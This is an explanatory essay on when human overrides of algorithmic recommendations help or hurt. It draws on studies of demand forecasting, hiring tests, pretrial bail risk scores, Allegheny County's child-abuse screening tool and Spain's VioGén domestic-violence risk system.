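Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), writing in a special issue of *Management Science*, make the most useful attempt to explain both kinds of error. According to the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, they found that people tend to take the same weighted average of their own forecast and the algorithm's, whether or not they have valuable private information.

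Suppose a shop's algorithm predicts sales of 100 units and the manager always averages its forecast with their own. On an ordinary day, the manager guesses 120 for no good reason and settles on 110, when 100 would have been better. On another day, the manager knows that a festival will take place outside the shop, correctly expects sales of 200 and settles on 150. The manager gave the algorithm too little weight on the ordinary day and too much on the festival day. Asking the manager to trust the algorithm more would reduce the first error but increase the second.

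Balakrishnan and colleagues reduced the problem by telling people which facts the algorithm used. A manager who knows that the algorithm ignores local events can better judge when to override it. Giving people this information addresses the cause more directly than capping their adjustments, although the evidence comes from three demand-forecasting experiments rather than from a working company.

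Feedback about people's own performance can also reduce algorithm aversion. In a hiring experiment by Dargnies and colleagues (2024), described in the same introduction, managers who learned how well they had done were more willing to delegate to an algorithm (50% against 34%).

Outside the laboratory, people often don't get complete feedback. If a doctor decides against a biopsy that a machine recommended, the doctor may never find out whether the machine was right. ESMT Berlin (2023) describes a mathematical model of this problem by Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan. In their model, a person supervising a machine can remain uncertain indefinitely about which of them is more accurate, and so may keep overriding the machine even when it is the more accurate one.

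### What company records show

Company records can show whether overrides helped when the people making them had private information and faced real consequences. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies, where software forecast demand for each product and a planner could then change the number. Comparing the original and adjusted forecasts with actual demand showed whether each adjustment had helped.

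Adjustments improved accuracy on average at three of the four companies. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often made forecasts less accurate. Upward adjustments were much less likely than downward ones to improve a forecast, and they were more often in the wrong direction. The researchers took this as a sign of optimism among planners.

Large adjustments may have done better because planners based them on private information. A planner who halves a forecast has probably heard something specific, such as the loss of a major customer, while one who takes off 3% may just be tinkering. If so, these companies should have discouraged small adjustments, whereas the student experiment supports allowing only small ones. The difference makes sense because the students knew nothing that the model lacked. A cap on the size of overrides is therefore better suited to settings where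 people and the system have the same information.

People may also have valuable knowledge but use it badly. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, tested this at a car parts retailer that used a data-driven tool to manage stock. Letting merchants override the tool reduced profit by nearly 6%. Yet George Mason University's summary of the study, *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), concludes that the merchants did have useful private information. It suggests letting them choose which products to stock and leaving the algorithm to divide the stock between shops.

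A later experiment supports using human knowledge at an earlier stage. Kesavan and colleagues (2025) studied a US chain of car-parts shops where people could adjust the forecasts that an inventory algorithm then used to work out orders. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* reports that this raised profit by 4.92% on average. The gains were greatest for products with high margins, little sales history or large suppliers.

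There is good reason to expect that changing an input is better than overriding an output. A merchant may know that demand for a part is about to rise without being able to work out how many units each shop should hold. By changing the forecast, the merchant passes on this knowledge and leaves the calculation to the algorithm. The two experiments do not prove that changing an input is always better, since they tested different arrangements and neither compared the two approaches directly.

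The 2025 experiment also showed that forecast accuracy does not fully measure an override's value. Running out of a high-margin part may cost a shop far more than having one left over. In that case, an adjustment that makes forecasts less accurate on average can still increase profit, just as a doctor may be right to act on a small probability of serious disease.

Other business studies find that people add the most when a model has little relevant data. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* describes a large retailer whose managers could improve forecasts by overriding the model when past data were limited or conditions were uncertain. Overrides made in response to pressure from other people or badly designed incentives could do harm. *Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing* reports an experiment in which a model of salespeople's pricing usually earned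 more than the salespeople did, except with uncommon products and unfamiliar clients, where the salespeople did better.

Private information does not easily explain the result for unfamiliar clients, because a salesperson presumably knows little about them too. The model's unusual unreliability in such cases may be enough to explain it. In the decision rule, $p$ can be high because the person knows something particular about the case or because the system has little data on similar cases. The second reason is easier to build into a policy, since a company can identify products with little sales history in advance.

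People may also rely less on their private information once they have an algorithm's advice. *Does AI Crowd Out Context*, a working paper, finds that radiologists got less value from a patient's clinical history when they also had an AI prediction. Some reduction is reasonable because the prediction already gives them part of what they need to know, but the reduction was about 2.6 times what the researchers' statistical benchmark would justify. The radiologists worked just as actively but paid less attention to the history. A hospital that keeps doctors in charge because they know the patient may therefore benefit less from that knowledge than it expects.

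### Managers who overrule hiring tests

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red by how well they were likely to do. Managers could still hire whomever they liked. The researchers counted it as an exception when a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one was available.

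Introducing the test increased the time that new employees stayed in the job by about 15%. Hoffman and colleagues then compared managers who made many exceptions with managers who made few. Employees hired by managers who made many exceptions left sooner, even when the managers had chosen from similar groups of applicants. If managers had overruled the test only when they knew something important about an applicant, those employees should have stayed at least as long as the others. The researchers conclude that managers often overruled the test because of bias or mistakes.

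This comparison partly avoids the problem that hiring records contain no job outcomes for people who weren't hired. Researchers face the same problem when they study bail judges. The comparison doesn't show that every exception was a bad one, because a manager who makes many exceptions may be right about some of them. Length of service is also only one measure of a good employee, and a manager might reasonably choose someone who will do excellent work for a year over someone who will do ordinary work for two.

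### Paying a price for being right

Even a worker who can tell when the system is wrong may decide not to say so. Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam ran a laboratory experiment, described in the ResponseSource press release *Workers are punished for ignoring AI advice*, in which some participants made decisions and others acted as managers who set their bonuses. The decision-makers could follow an AI recommendation or use their own judgement. Managers paid less to people who departed from the AI's recommendation, even when the departure was justified and led to a better outcome. According to Gaskell's *Managers Punish Employees For Not Using Gen AI To Make Decisions*, penalties were especially likely when the decision turned out badly.

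Decision-makers responded by following the AI even when their own judgement was better. According to the press release, this shows over-reliance on AI in many organisations, but a laboratory experiment can't establish that. Neither account gives the size of the penalties. Some suspicion of overrides may be reasonable if a manager knows that the AI is usually right and can't see what the worker saw. A penalty is harder to justify when the manager can see that the worker had good reasons.

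A penalty changes the worker's decision rule. Suppose that following a wrong output and rejecting a correct one each cost the worker 1, so the threshold for overriding is 50%. If the manager adds a penalty $k$ to every override, the worker will override only when

$$p > \frac{C+k}{C+M}.$$

With $k = 0.4$, the threshold rises to 70%. With $k = 1$, it reaches 100%, and the worker never gains by overriding, even though the written policy still permits it. If the manager penalises only overrides that turn out to be wrong, a penalty of 0.4 raises the threshold to about 58%. This smaller distortion still favours the system unless the manager applies an equal penalty for following wrong advice.

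*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) shows mathematically that people may follow a recommendation despite having good private information against it, if departing from it can trigger an audit or public criticism. The paper suggests changing the algorithm as well as the incentives. Under certain assumptions, the greater the penalty for departing from a particular recommendation, the less often the algorithm should give it.

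The effort of solving a problem can also discourage workers from overriding an AI, even without any punishment. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a worker can accept the AI's answer or solve the problem independently. If a correct decision is worth $2 to the worker and the effort is equivalent to losing 20 cents, solving the problem is worthwhile only if the worker is at least ten percentage points more likely than the AI to be right. The paper proposes a bonus for independent decisions to counteract this.

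Such a bonus could also encourage needless overrides, because some workers already have a reason to disagree too often. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) models a worker who wants to look skilled. The worker sometimes overrides the algorithm even when it is more likely to be right, because someone who never overrides it may struggle to explain why the company still needs them. Workers may therefore override too often if their managers are more suspicious of constant agreement with the system than of disagreement, and too rarely if the reverse is true.

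Penalties for false overrides can make an override record look better while decisions get worse. Suppose 100 outputs each have a 55% chance of being wrong, another 100 each have an 80% chance, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Without a penalty, the worker overrides all 200 and is right on about 135, or 68%. If a penalty leads the worker to override only outputs with at least a 70% chance of being wrong, the worker overrides just the second 100 and is right on about 80%. An auditor looking only at the overrides would see an improvement. But the worker now accepts about 55 wrong outputs to avoid about 45 false overrides, so the company makes about ten more mistakes than it would without the penalty.

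## Bail judges: measuring whether overrides beat the algorithm

Courts often can't check an override against what happened later, as a company can when it compares an overridden sales forecast with actual sales. If a judge jails someone whom an algorithm would have released, nobody finds out how that person would have behaved while free. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) still found a way to estimate whether judges' overrides were better than the algorithm's recommendations, using bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic US city.

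### The court and its risk score

After an arrest, a bail judge decides whether the defendant waits at home or in jail until the case ends. The law in this city lets judges consider only the risk of pretrial misconduct, which means missing a court date or getting arrested for a new crime. An algorithm adds up points for facts such as age at first arrest, earlier convictions and pending charges, and gives each of the two risks a score from 1 to 6. It recommends detention if the new-crime score is 6 and otherwise recommends release, sometimes with regular check-ins.

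The judge receives a report with the scores, the recommendation and some facts that the algorithm ignores, such as details of the charges and a court officer's notes about threats or mental illness. Judges usually decide from this report before the hearing, which tends to last less than five minutes. The researchers could therefore see most of what the judges knew.

Their data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020.

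| Algorithm's recommendation | Cases | Overridden | Override rate | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 31,992 | 3,784 | 12% | 14% |
| Detain | 5,863 | 3,142 | 54% | 29% |

"Release" here means the defendant got out at some point before the case ended, including by paying bail. Of the defendants released against a recommendation to detain, 82% got out on money bail. Some of these "overrides" therefore depended on whether the defendant could raise the money as well as on what the judge wanted.

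### Selective outcomes

Researchers can observe misconduct only for defendants who were released. This makes misconduct a selective outcome, one that can be observed only for cases decided one way, as in the hiring records. Selective outcomes make an override record very hard to interpret.

In the table, 29% of the defendants whom judges released against the algorithm's advice went on to commit misconduct. This doesn't show that the judges were wrong to release them, because a judge could reasonably think that a 29% risk is too low to justify jailing someone. The 3,784 overrides in the other direction are even less informative, because none of them has a usable outcome.

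Angelova and colleagues show that the raw data reveal little about whether judges beat the algorithm, because no one can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. About 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm if none of those defendants would have committed misconduct, but none of the judges did if all of them would have.

### Estimating what nobody observed

The researchers could get around this problem because judges differ in how many people they release. Judges rotate through the court's day and night shifts, so within a given kind of shift, defendants get a judge almost at random. The researchers checked that lenient and strict judges received similar defendants. A lenient judge's cases therefore provide evidence about people a strict judge would have jailed.

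The method has five steps:

1. Choose a cutoff on the risk score and take all defendants at or below it. These are the people the algorithm would release if the city used that cutoff.
2. For each judge, calculate what share of this group the judge released and how many of those released committed misconduct.
3. Plot the judges on a graph, draw a line through the points and extend it to a release rate of 100%. The line's height there estimates how much misconduct there would be if everyone in the group went free.
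4. Repeat this for other cutoffs, to get the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate from about 70% to 100%.
5. Compare each judge's misconduct rate with the algorithm's at the same release rate.

A judge can override the algorithm without disagreeing about who is risky. Under the decision rule, a judge who thinks jail does great harm should release more people than one who worries mainly about crime. The last step therefore compares each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, which separates skill at predicting misconduct from views about how bad each kind of mistake is.

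Here is an example with invented numbers. Three judges each hear 1,250 similar cases, and the algorithm would release the 1,000 defendants with the lowest scores, a release rate of 80%. The judges release only some of those 1,000:

| Judge | Low-scoring defendants released | Misconduct among them | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 700 | 70 | 10% |
| Moderate | 800 | 88 | 11% |
| Lenient | 900 | 108 | 12% |

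The rate rises by one point for every 100 extra releases, so the line reaches 13% when all 1,000 defendants are released. Suppose the moderate judge also released 200 defendants with higher scores, and 62 of them committed misconduct. The judge would then have released 1,000 people in total, the same number as the algorithm, with 150 cases of misconduct. That is a rate of 15%, two points above the algorithm's 13%. If only 32 of the 200 had committed misconduct, the judge's rate would have been 12%, one point below the algorithm's.

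Without the extrapolation, a researcher might use the misconduct rate of the low-scoring defendants whom the three judges released, which is about 11%. This would make the algorithm look two percentage points better than it is, because the judges had jailed some of the riskier low-scoring defendants.

### How the judges did

The judges' decisions led to a misconduct rate among released defendants that was 2.4 percentage points higher (standard error 0.5) than the algorithm's decisions would have produced at the same release rates. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better, and that 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random.

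Angelova and colleagues published the study in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025. Its abstract still gives the 90% and 10% figures and describes most judges' overrides as no better than random. The 2.4-point and 69% figures come from the 2023 working paper.

The comparison with the algorithm is much more robust than the comparison with a lottery. The researchers repeated the analysis with different methods, definitions of misconduct and groups of defendants:

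| Version of the analysis | Judges worse than the algorithm | Judges worse than a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 90% | 69% |
| Curved line instead of a straight one | 98% | 92% |
| No adjustment for shifts | 97% | 41% |
| Missed court dates only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |
| New violent arrests only | 94% | 92% |
| Misconduct weighted by its cost to society | 91% | 80% |
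| Defendants with felony charges only | 78% | 14% |

In another test, they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge, then assumed that either all or none of the people that judge had detained would have committed misconduct if released. Between 87% and 90% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

Another reason to be cautious about the lottery result is that it relies on an estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if the court released everyone, compared with 15.9% of those the judges did release. For both figures to be right, only about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct, a lower rate than among those released. That's hard to believe, because about 42% of the detained defendants had the highest new-crime score, and 29% of the people released with that score committed misconduct. But a standard error of one point in the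 14.7% becomes almost six points in the 9%, so the detained defendants could easily have been as risky as those released. There is good evidence that most judges did worse than the algorithm, but only weak evidence that most did worse than a lottery.

The researchers point out that releasing everyone would reduce the misconduct rate among released defendants. By their figures, it would still increase total misconduct, from about 132 to 147 cases per 1,000 defendants, because more people would be free to commit it. Whether releasing everyone would be worth that increase depends on how much jail harms the people who would have behaved well.

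### Similar overrides, different results

The method describes the judges as a group better than it grades any one of them. Even with about 610 cases per judge on average, the individual estimates were too noisy to identify reliably who was good. The researchers therefore split the judges into 19 who had a reasonable chance of being better than the algorithm and 43 who were very likely to be worse. The first group is more than 10% of the judges, so it probably includes some who were slightly worse than the algorithm.

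Defendants' misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's under the 19 more skilled judges and 3.5 points above it under the other 43. Both figures are probably exaggerated, because the researchers sorted the judges using the same noisy data. But luck doesn't explain all of the difference, since judges who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second half (correlation 0.64 after correcting for noise).

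The two groups overrode the algorithm at similar rates, and their release rates were nearly identical at every risk score. They also responded similarly to the facts that the algorithm uses. Both were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release someone on probation or parole than someone else with the same score. An auditor who looked only at how often judges overrode the algorithm, or at the risk scores of the defendants involved, would have learned almost nothing about which judges made good overrides.

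To find the source of the difference, the researchers trained a separate model to imitate each group's decisions using only the algorithm's inputs. Misconduct rates were almost the same under the two models. The skilled judges did 1.7 points better than their model, and the others did 2.8 points worse than theirs. This suggests that the skilled judges gained from information the algorithm lacked, while the others mostly added noise when they tried to use such information. In terms of Meehl's broken-leg problem, a minority of judges seem to recognise real exceptions.

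Some of the noise came from details that seemed important but did little to predict misconduct, such as an out-of-state address. The less skilled judges were nine percentage points less likely to release a defendant with such an address, compared with three points for the skilled judges. The less skilled judges also gave less weight to a charge of violence against an adult, which did predict misconduct.

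The less skilled judges also seemed to overreact to unrelated cases. In the four shifts after they heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points. The skilled judges' rate hardly changed after such cases, but the difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.064). Across all judges, the release rate fell by ten points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants.

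In a survey of 28 of the judges, the skilled ones reported giving less weight to race and more to mental health, drug use and financial resources. Years of experience, gender and political party did not predict skill. Former police officers were less likely to be in the skilled group.

The two groups also set different conditions for release. The less skilled judges were ten percentage points more likely to require money bail, while the skilled judges more often required supervision, drug or alcohol treatment, or no contact with a victim. If supervision or treatment prevents misconduct, some of the skilled judges may have had better results because they set better conditions, even if they were no better at predicting misconduct or choosing whom to release. Replacing them with an algorithm would then lose that benefit unless someone else set the conditions.

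### Judges with other aims

A judge who appears unskilled may be pursuing something the study doesn't measure. One judge might worry much more about violence than about missed court dates, and another might be reluctant to jail a parent of young children.

Several results in the robustness table address the first possibility. Most judges were still worse than the algorithm when the researchers counted only violent arrests or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost. Racial fairness doesn't explain the results either, since judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to have smaller racial gaps in release. In each group defined by race, age, education or type of charge, at least 74% of judges were worse than the algorithm.

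These tests are much less informative about aims that depend on the details of a case. A judge could release parents because their children need them, and do so within every racial and age group. That judge would have more misconduct at the same release rate. The law in this city doesn't allow that aim, so it is fair to say that the judge does worse at the task the law sets. But that doesn't mean the judge is bad at predicting misconduct, as Angelova and colleagues acknowledge.

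### A trial with a different answer

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about a risk score in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025). They ran a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges choose between cash bail and release without a deposit. In randomly selected cases, the judge saw scores from the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used risk tool, and a recommendation based on them. The analysis uses interim data on 1,891 first arrests.

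Randomisation is another way to deal with selective outcomes. It makes large groups of cases alike, so about the same share of people in each would commit misconduct if released without bail. Suppose, using invented numbers, that judges who see the score set cash bail for 20 more people per 1,000 than judges who don't, and 10 fewer per 1,000 commit misconduct after release without bail. Then 10 of the 20 extra bail decisions were for people who would have committed misconduct, and the other 10 were needless. The researchers can calculate the change in both kinds of mistake without knowing what any particular defendant would have done.

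Seeing the algorithm's recommendations did not make judges more accurate. The recommendations alone were less accurate than the judges' decisions, mainly because they called for cash bail for too many people who would have behaved well. The researchers could estimate only a range for this second comparison, because the algorithm did not make the decisions for any group in the trial.

Judges who saw the recommendations overrode 48% of those for cash bail and 11% of those for release, according to Ben-Michael and colleagues' counts. These rates are close to the 54% and 12% in the mid-Atlantic city. But judges who had not seen the recommendations disagreed with 57% and 15% of them, so most of the apparent overrides would have happened anyway.

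The two studies measure different things, so their findings may not contradict each other. The Wisconsin tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while judges imposed it in about 25%. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the tool's recommendations unchanged, so an overly strict cutoff counted against the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the cutoff to match each judge's release rate, so they tested only how well the algorithm ranked defendants. An algorithm can rank defendants well and still recommend bail too often. Judges can then improve on its recommendations by overriding the harsh ones, even if they rank defendants less accurately than it does. The studies also used different risk tools and kinds of cases, so the cutoff may not explain the whole disagreement.

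### Blame and elections

Judges, like researchers, see how defendants behave on bail only when they are released. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody can see it when a judge jails someone who would have behaved well. McKay (2025) notes in *Who decides?* that this asymmetry may push judges towards harsher decisions.

A recommendation can affect a judge's decision by giving the judge someone else to blame. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025) examines such a change in Kentucky. Court officers there phoned judges with the facts of each case and could tell them whether an algorithm rated the defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law made no money bail the recommendation for all defendants rated low or moderate risk. The algorithm stayed the same. Judges could override the recommendation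 by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk".

Before the law, judges set no money bail in only 32% of cases, although about 90% of cases were low or moderate risk. After the law took effect, decisions to set no money bail rose by about 50% for those two groups. Some of that increase may have come from judges who had not previously asked for the risk level, because the law also required them to consider it. Albright estimates that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, she attributes a 30% to 40% increase to the recommendation itself, for cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

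She also looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Decisions to set no money bail for them still rose by about 15 percentage points, even though judges hardly needed an algorithm to know that these defendants were low-risk.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made mistakes less damaging for judges, who could now say that they had followed the legislature's advice. A simplified version of her model, again with invented numbers, shows the effect. Suppose a judge considers being blamed for a released defendant's misconduct five times as bad as jailing a defendant, and money bail always means jail. The judge will then set bail when the chance of misconduct is above 20%. If the recommendation halves the blame, the threshold rises to 40%, although the judge's estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

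The Kentucky results fit this explanation but don't prove it. Judges may also have accepted the legislature's view of how much risk is tolerable, or found it easier not to give a reason. The effect was unusually large. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

Fear of blame might also explain some of the apparent poor judgement in the mid-Atlantic city. Albright suggests that judges may release fewer people after a violent case because they expect more public scrutiny. If so, training judges to ignore irrelevant events would not fully solve the problem, because they would still fear blame.

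Elections provide more direct evidence that scrutiny changes how judges use an algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that just before competitive partisan elections, bail judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions soon returned to normal, and misconduct rates changed little. A court that looked only at its override record would see judges agreeing more with the algorithm before an election and might wrongly conclude that they had learned to use it better.

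## Child-abuse and domestic-violence risk scores: two agencies with different override patterns

A defendant's later behaviour rarely shows whether an algorithm's score for that person was wrong. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault caused the county's child-protection tool to show staff some scores that differed from those its model should have produced. Researchers could recalculate the scores afterwards to identify the wrong ones and see how staff had responded to them.

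### The score and the call worker

When someone phones the county's hotline about possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to screen the call in, which sends a social worker to investigate, or screen it out. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied these decisions before and after August 2016, when the county added a risk score.

The score comes from two models that use official records, such as earlier welfare contacts and criminal history, on everyone connected with the call. One estimates the chance that the authorities will place a child outside the home, and the other the chance of another call about that child. The tool converts each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest score any child has from either model.

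If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels the call a "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, the worker can still screen the call out if a supervisor approves. The county didn't expect workers to follow the score every time, because they must also consider what the caller said and any recent investigation of the family. A worker may therefore agree that a family is high-risk and still decide against another visit.

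### What staff did with wrong scores

The tool's live database queries sometimes returned zero when a family had a relevant record. Most displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but some calls got the mandatory label by mistake and others should have gotten it but didn't. The data cover 11,802 calls in which the worker had a real choice and saw a score.

| Calls | Screened in |
|---|---|
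| All calls with the mandatory label | 66% |
| Calls with the label by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct score the same or lower | around 30% |

Staff overrode 43% of the wrong mandatory labels and 34% of all mandatory labels, even though every override needed a supervisor's approval. The gap between wrong and correct labels must have been larger than these nine percentage points, because the 34% includes the wrong labels. If a quarter of the labels were wrong, for example, staff would have overridden 31% of the correct ones, a gap of 12 points.

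The 43% catch rate may be better than it sounds, because "wrong" here means only that the correct placement score was below 18. A child with a correct score of 17 might well have needed a visit.

Staff seemed better at correcting scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in about twice as many when the correct score was higher than the one displayed. When the displayed score was too high, they clearly adjusted for the error only at the top of the scale. This pattern would make sense if staff thought missing a child in danger was worse than making an unnecessary visit, but De-Arteaga and colleagues did not test this explanation.

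### How staff could tell

Call workers could open the family's records, where the correct history was still available even when the tool had read it as zero. They had also heard the caller's account, which the models did not use. They had learned to screen calls before the tool existed, so they knew how to interpret the records without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that workers who join later may not have this skill.

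The tool displayed no explanation and none of the facts behind the score. Showing those facts might have exposed the false zeros, but it might also have led workers to stop opening the records and miss more errors.

Workers could have done all of this without realising that the tool was faulty. Someone who hears an alarming call and reads a long history of neglect will tend to screen the call in regardless of the score. In the heart-sound trial, too, people rejected many individual errors, but few noticed that the system was failing. So even if staff catch many errors, they may not report that the system is broken.

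### What the Allegheny study cannot show

One weakness is that some recalculated scores differed from the displayed scores because the records had changed since the call, for instance when staff identified a different adult as the perpetrator. An investigation could cause such changes. If screening a call in tended to add damaging facts to the record, the recalculated score would rise and the displayed score would look too low. Workers would then seem better at spotting scores that were too low than they were.

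De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes mattered less than the database fault, but one of their results is a reason for caution. Before the tool arrived, staff screened in 58% of the calls that would have qualified for the mandatory label. Afterwards they screened in 71%. That share was about the same whatever score they saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. If the label and the high score caused the rise, the share for calls displayed without them should have stayed closer to 58%.

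The study also can't show whether the overrides made children safer. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and for 15% of the rest. This suggests that call workers had picked out families who needed help. But this outcome is missing for the wrongly labelled calls that staff screened out, which are the overrides that needed a supervisor's approval. Opening a case is also another official's judgement, possibly based on the same records, and doesn't measure harm to a child.

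### Spanish police and the 95% figure

Spanish police appear to override their risk scores much less often. The interior ministry introduced their scoring system, VioGén, in 2007. It estimates the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will suffer it again. An officer interviews her, checks other sources where possible and fills in a form, which had 35 risk indicators under the 2019 rules. A fixed formula turns the answers into a risk level, which determines her protection, from occasional follow-up calls to round-the-clock surveillance. Officers later reassess the risk with a second form.

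Officials said Spanish police accept VioGén's risk scores about 95% of the time, according to a New York Times investigation carried by The Star. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit, gives the same figure and concludes that the decision is being left to an algorithm. But AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) attributes the 95% to a 2014 study. The investigation and the audit may be repeating that result, so they may not be independent evidence of what officers do now.

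Martínez Garay (2025), in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, describes a second scale, added to the system in 2019, that estimates the risk of very serious or lethal violence. When this risk is high, the software automatically raises cases at the two lowest levels to medium or high. Officers may therefore have less need to raise such scores by hand than in 2014, which would lower their override rate even if they were as attentive as before.

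### Whether officers can lower a score

Under the current rules, set out in the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), officers can raise a score but not lower it. The introduction refers generally to officers agreeing or disagreeing with the result, but the operative rules for both forms permit only increases. Martínez Garay describes the same limit under the 2019 protocol, and a poster by Martinez, Garcia and colleagues also states that the officer cannot reduce the level.

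Officers have recorded a lower risk level than the algorithm's at least once. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a case in which the algorithm rated a woman's risk as "low" and the officers, without further enquiries, recorded "not appreciated", the lowest level at the time. In September 2020 a Spanish court held the ministry responsible for failing to protect her properly. This is probably the case of Stefany González Escarraman, whose husband killed her in 2016. If so, it predates the 2019 protocol and doesn't contradict the present rule. It would also mean that officers had lowered the algorithm's risk level before a death that press coverage presents as a software failure.

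An upward-only rule is reasonable if leaving a woman without protection is much worse than protecting her unnecessarily. But officers can't lower a score that is too high, and the unneeded protection takes up time that other women may need. A police union told the Times that some officers are each responsible for more than 100 victims.

### Why 95% acceptance does not prove rubber-stamping

The upward-only rule increases the acceptance rate. An officer who thinks a score is too high has to keep it, and nobody can raise a score already at the top. The 95% therefore includes scores officers agreed with, scores they never examined and perhaps some they would have lowered.

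Compared with Allegheny's call workers, Spanish officers also know less that isn't already in the score. Allegheny's models used official records, while the worker also had information from the phone call. In Spain, the officer who hears the woman's account enters much of it into the form, so the score reflects much of what the officer knows. Even an attentive officer should therefore find fewer reasons to override it. The two override rates also measure different things, because Allegheny's 34% is for decisions about whether to investigate a family and Spain's 5% is for the risk level itself.

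Most of the lowest scores also seem to have been reasonable to accept. Martínez Garay recounts a study of 407 cases by López-Ossorio and colleagues. López-Ossorio is a psychologist who helped create VioGén. Only 3 of the 211 women with the lowest score reported the same man again within three months, compared with 17 of the 196 women with higher scores. Some women will have suffered new violence without reporting it, so the real numbers were probably higher.

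An officer's judgement can also affect the score through the information entered. Police officers told Martínez Garay's team that almost every item on the form requires some interpretation, such as whether a man's jealousy is exaggerated. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, found something similar among US officers who prepare risk scores for bail hearings. In Virginia, officers had to justify formal overrides in writing, but some also influenced the inputs, sometimes without leaving a digital trace. One officer objected to a narrow reading of "employed" and cared only whether the person worked 20 hours a week. An auditor who counted only formal overrides would miss this influence.

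The same thing could happen under VioGén's current rules. Officers can complete the first form as often as necessary within 72 hours, before sending their report to the court, and only the final version goes into the case file. This is useful when new facts emerge, but an officer who disagrees with a score could also change an answer to get a different score, and the final version would show no override.

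### The 98 killings

The New York Times also examined judicial reports on 98 women whose partners or former partners killed them after a VioGén assessment. Of these women, 55 (56%) had negligible or low risk scores. *AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026) gives the figure as 55 out of 247, but 247 is the total number of women killed after an assessment. The ministry declined to disclose the scores for the 247, so the newspaper had scores for only the 98.

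A majority sounds damning until one considers how common low scores are. About 83% of active cases were in the low-risk groups at the time of the investigation. If the scores had been unrelated to the risk of being killed, about 81 of the 98 women should have had negligible or low scores. The actual number was 55, while 43 had higher scores, compared with an expected 17. On these figures, a woman with a higher score was almost four times as likely to be killed as one with a low score:

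$$\frac{43/17}{55/83} \approx 3.8.$$

This estimate is crude because the killings happened over more than a decade, while the 83% describes a single point in time. Protection may also have prevented some killings of women with high scores, in which case the scores identified danger better than the ratio suggests. The ministry objects that some killings happened more than a year after the first assessment and that a different partner committed others.

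The low scores may still have done harm. According to the ministry, about 14% of women with a low score and 8% of those with a negligible one reported being harmed again. But the 55 deaths can't show how officers used the scores, because the count doesn't include what the officers knew. It doesn't separate officers who accepted a low score despite a clear threat from those who had no way of learning about the threat.

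Lobna Hemid received a low score in January 2022, and her husband killed her seven weeks later. Neighbours had heard her screams during the earlier attack, but they told the Times that police never interviewed them. Hemid had been tired during questioning and wanted to go home. The police may have accepted the score too readily, but they also seem to have missed evidence that could have changed it or given them a reason to raise it.

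### What would show rubber-stamping

To tell whether officers are rubber-stamping, the ministry would need to know what they thought before they saw the score. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher quoted in the Times investigation, suggests having people state their own decision first. If officers often rated women as high-risk and then accepted low scores without new evidence, that would strongly suggest undue deference.

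The ministry could also ask specialists to review a random sample of accepted scores without telling them the score or what happened later. They would need the interview notes and any evidence police could reasonably have found. Earlier versions of the form, the time officers spent on it and their reasons for raising a score would help show whether officers considered the scores carefully or accepted them out of habit. The analysis would have to include women who were not attacked again as well as those who were, and allow for the protection each woman received.

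Heavy caseloads and too few trained officers are among the reasons rubber-stamping is plausible, but we can't tell from the 95% figure how common it is.

### What changed in 2025

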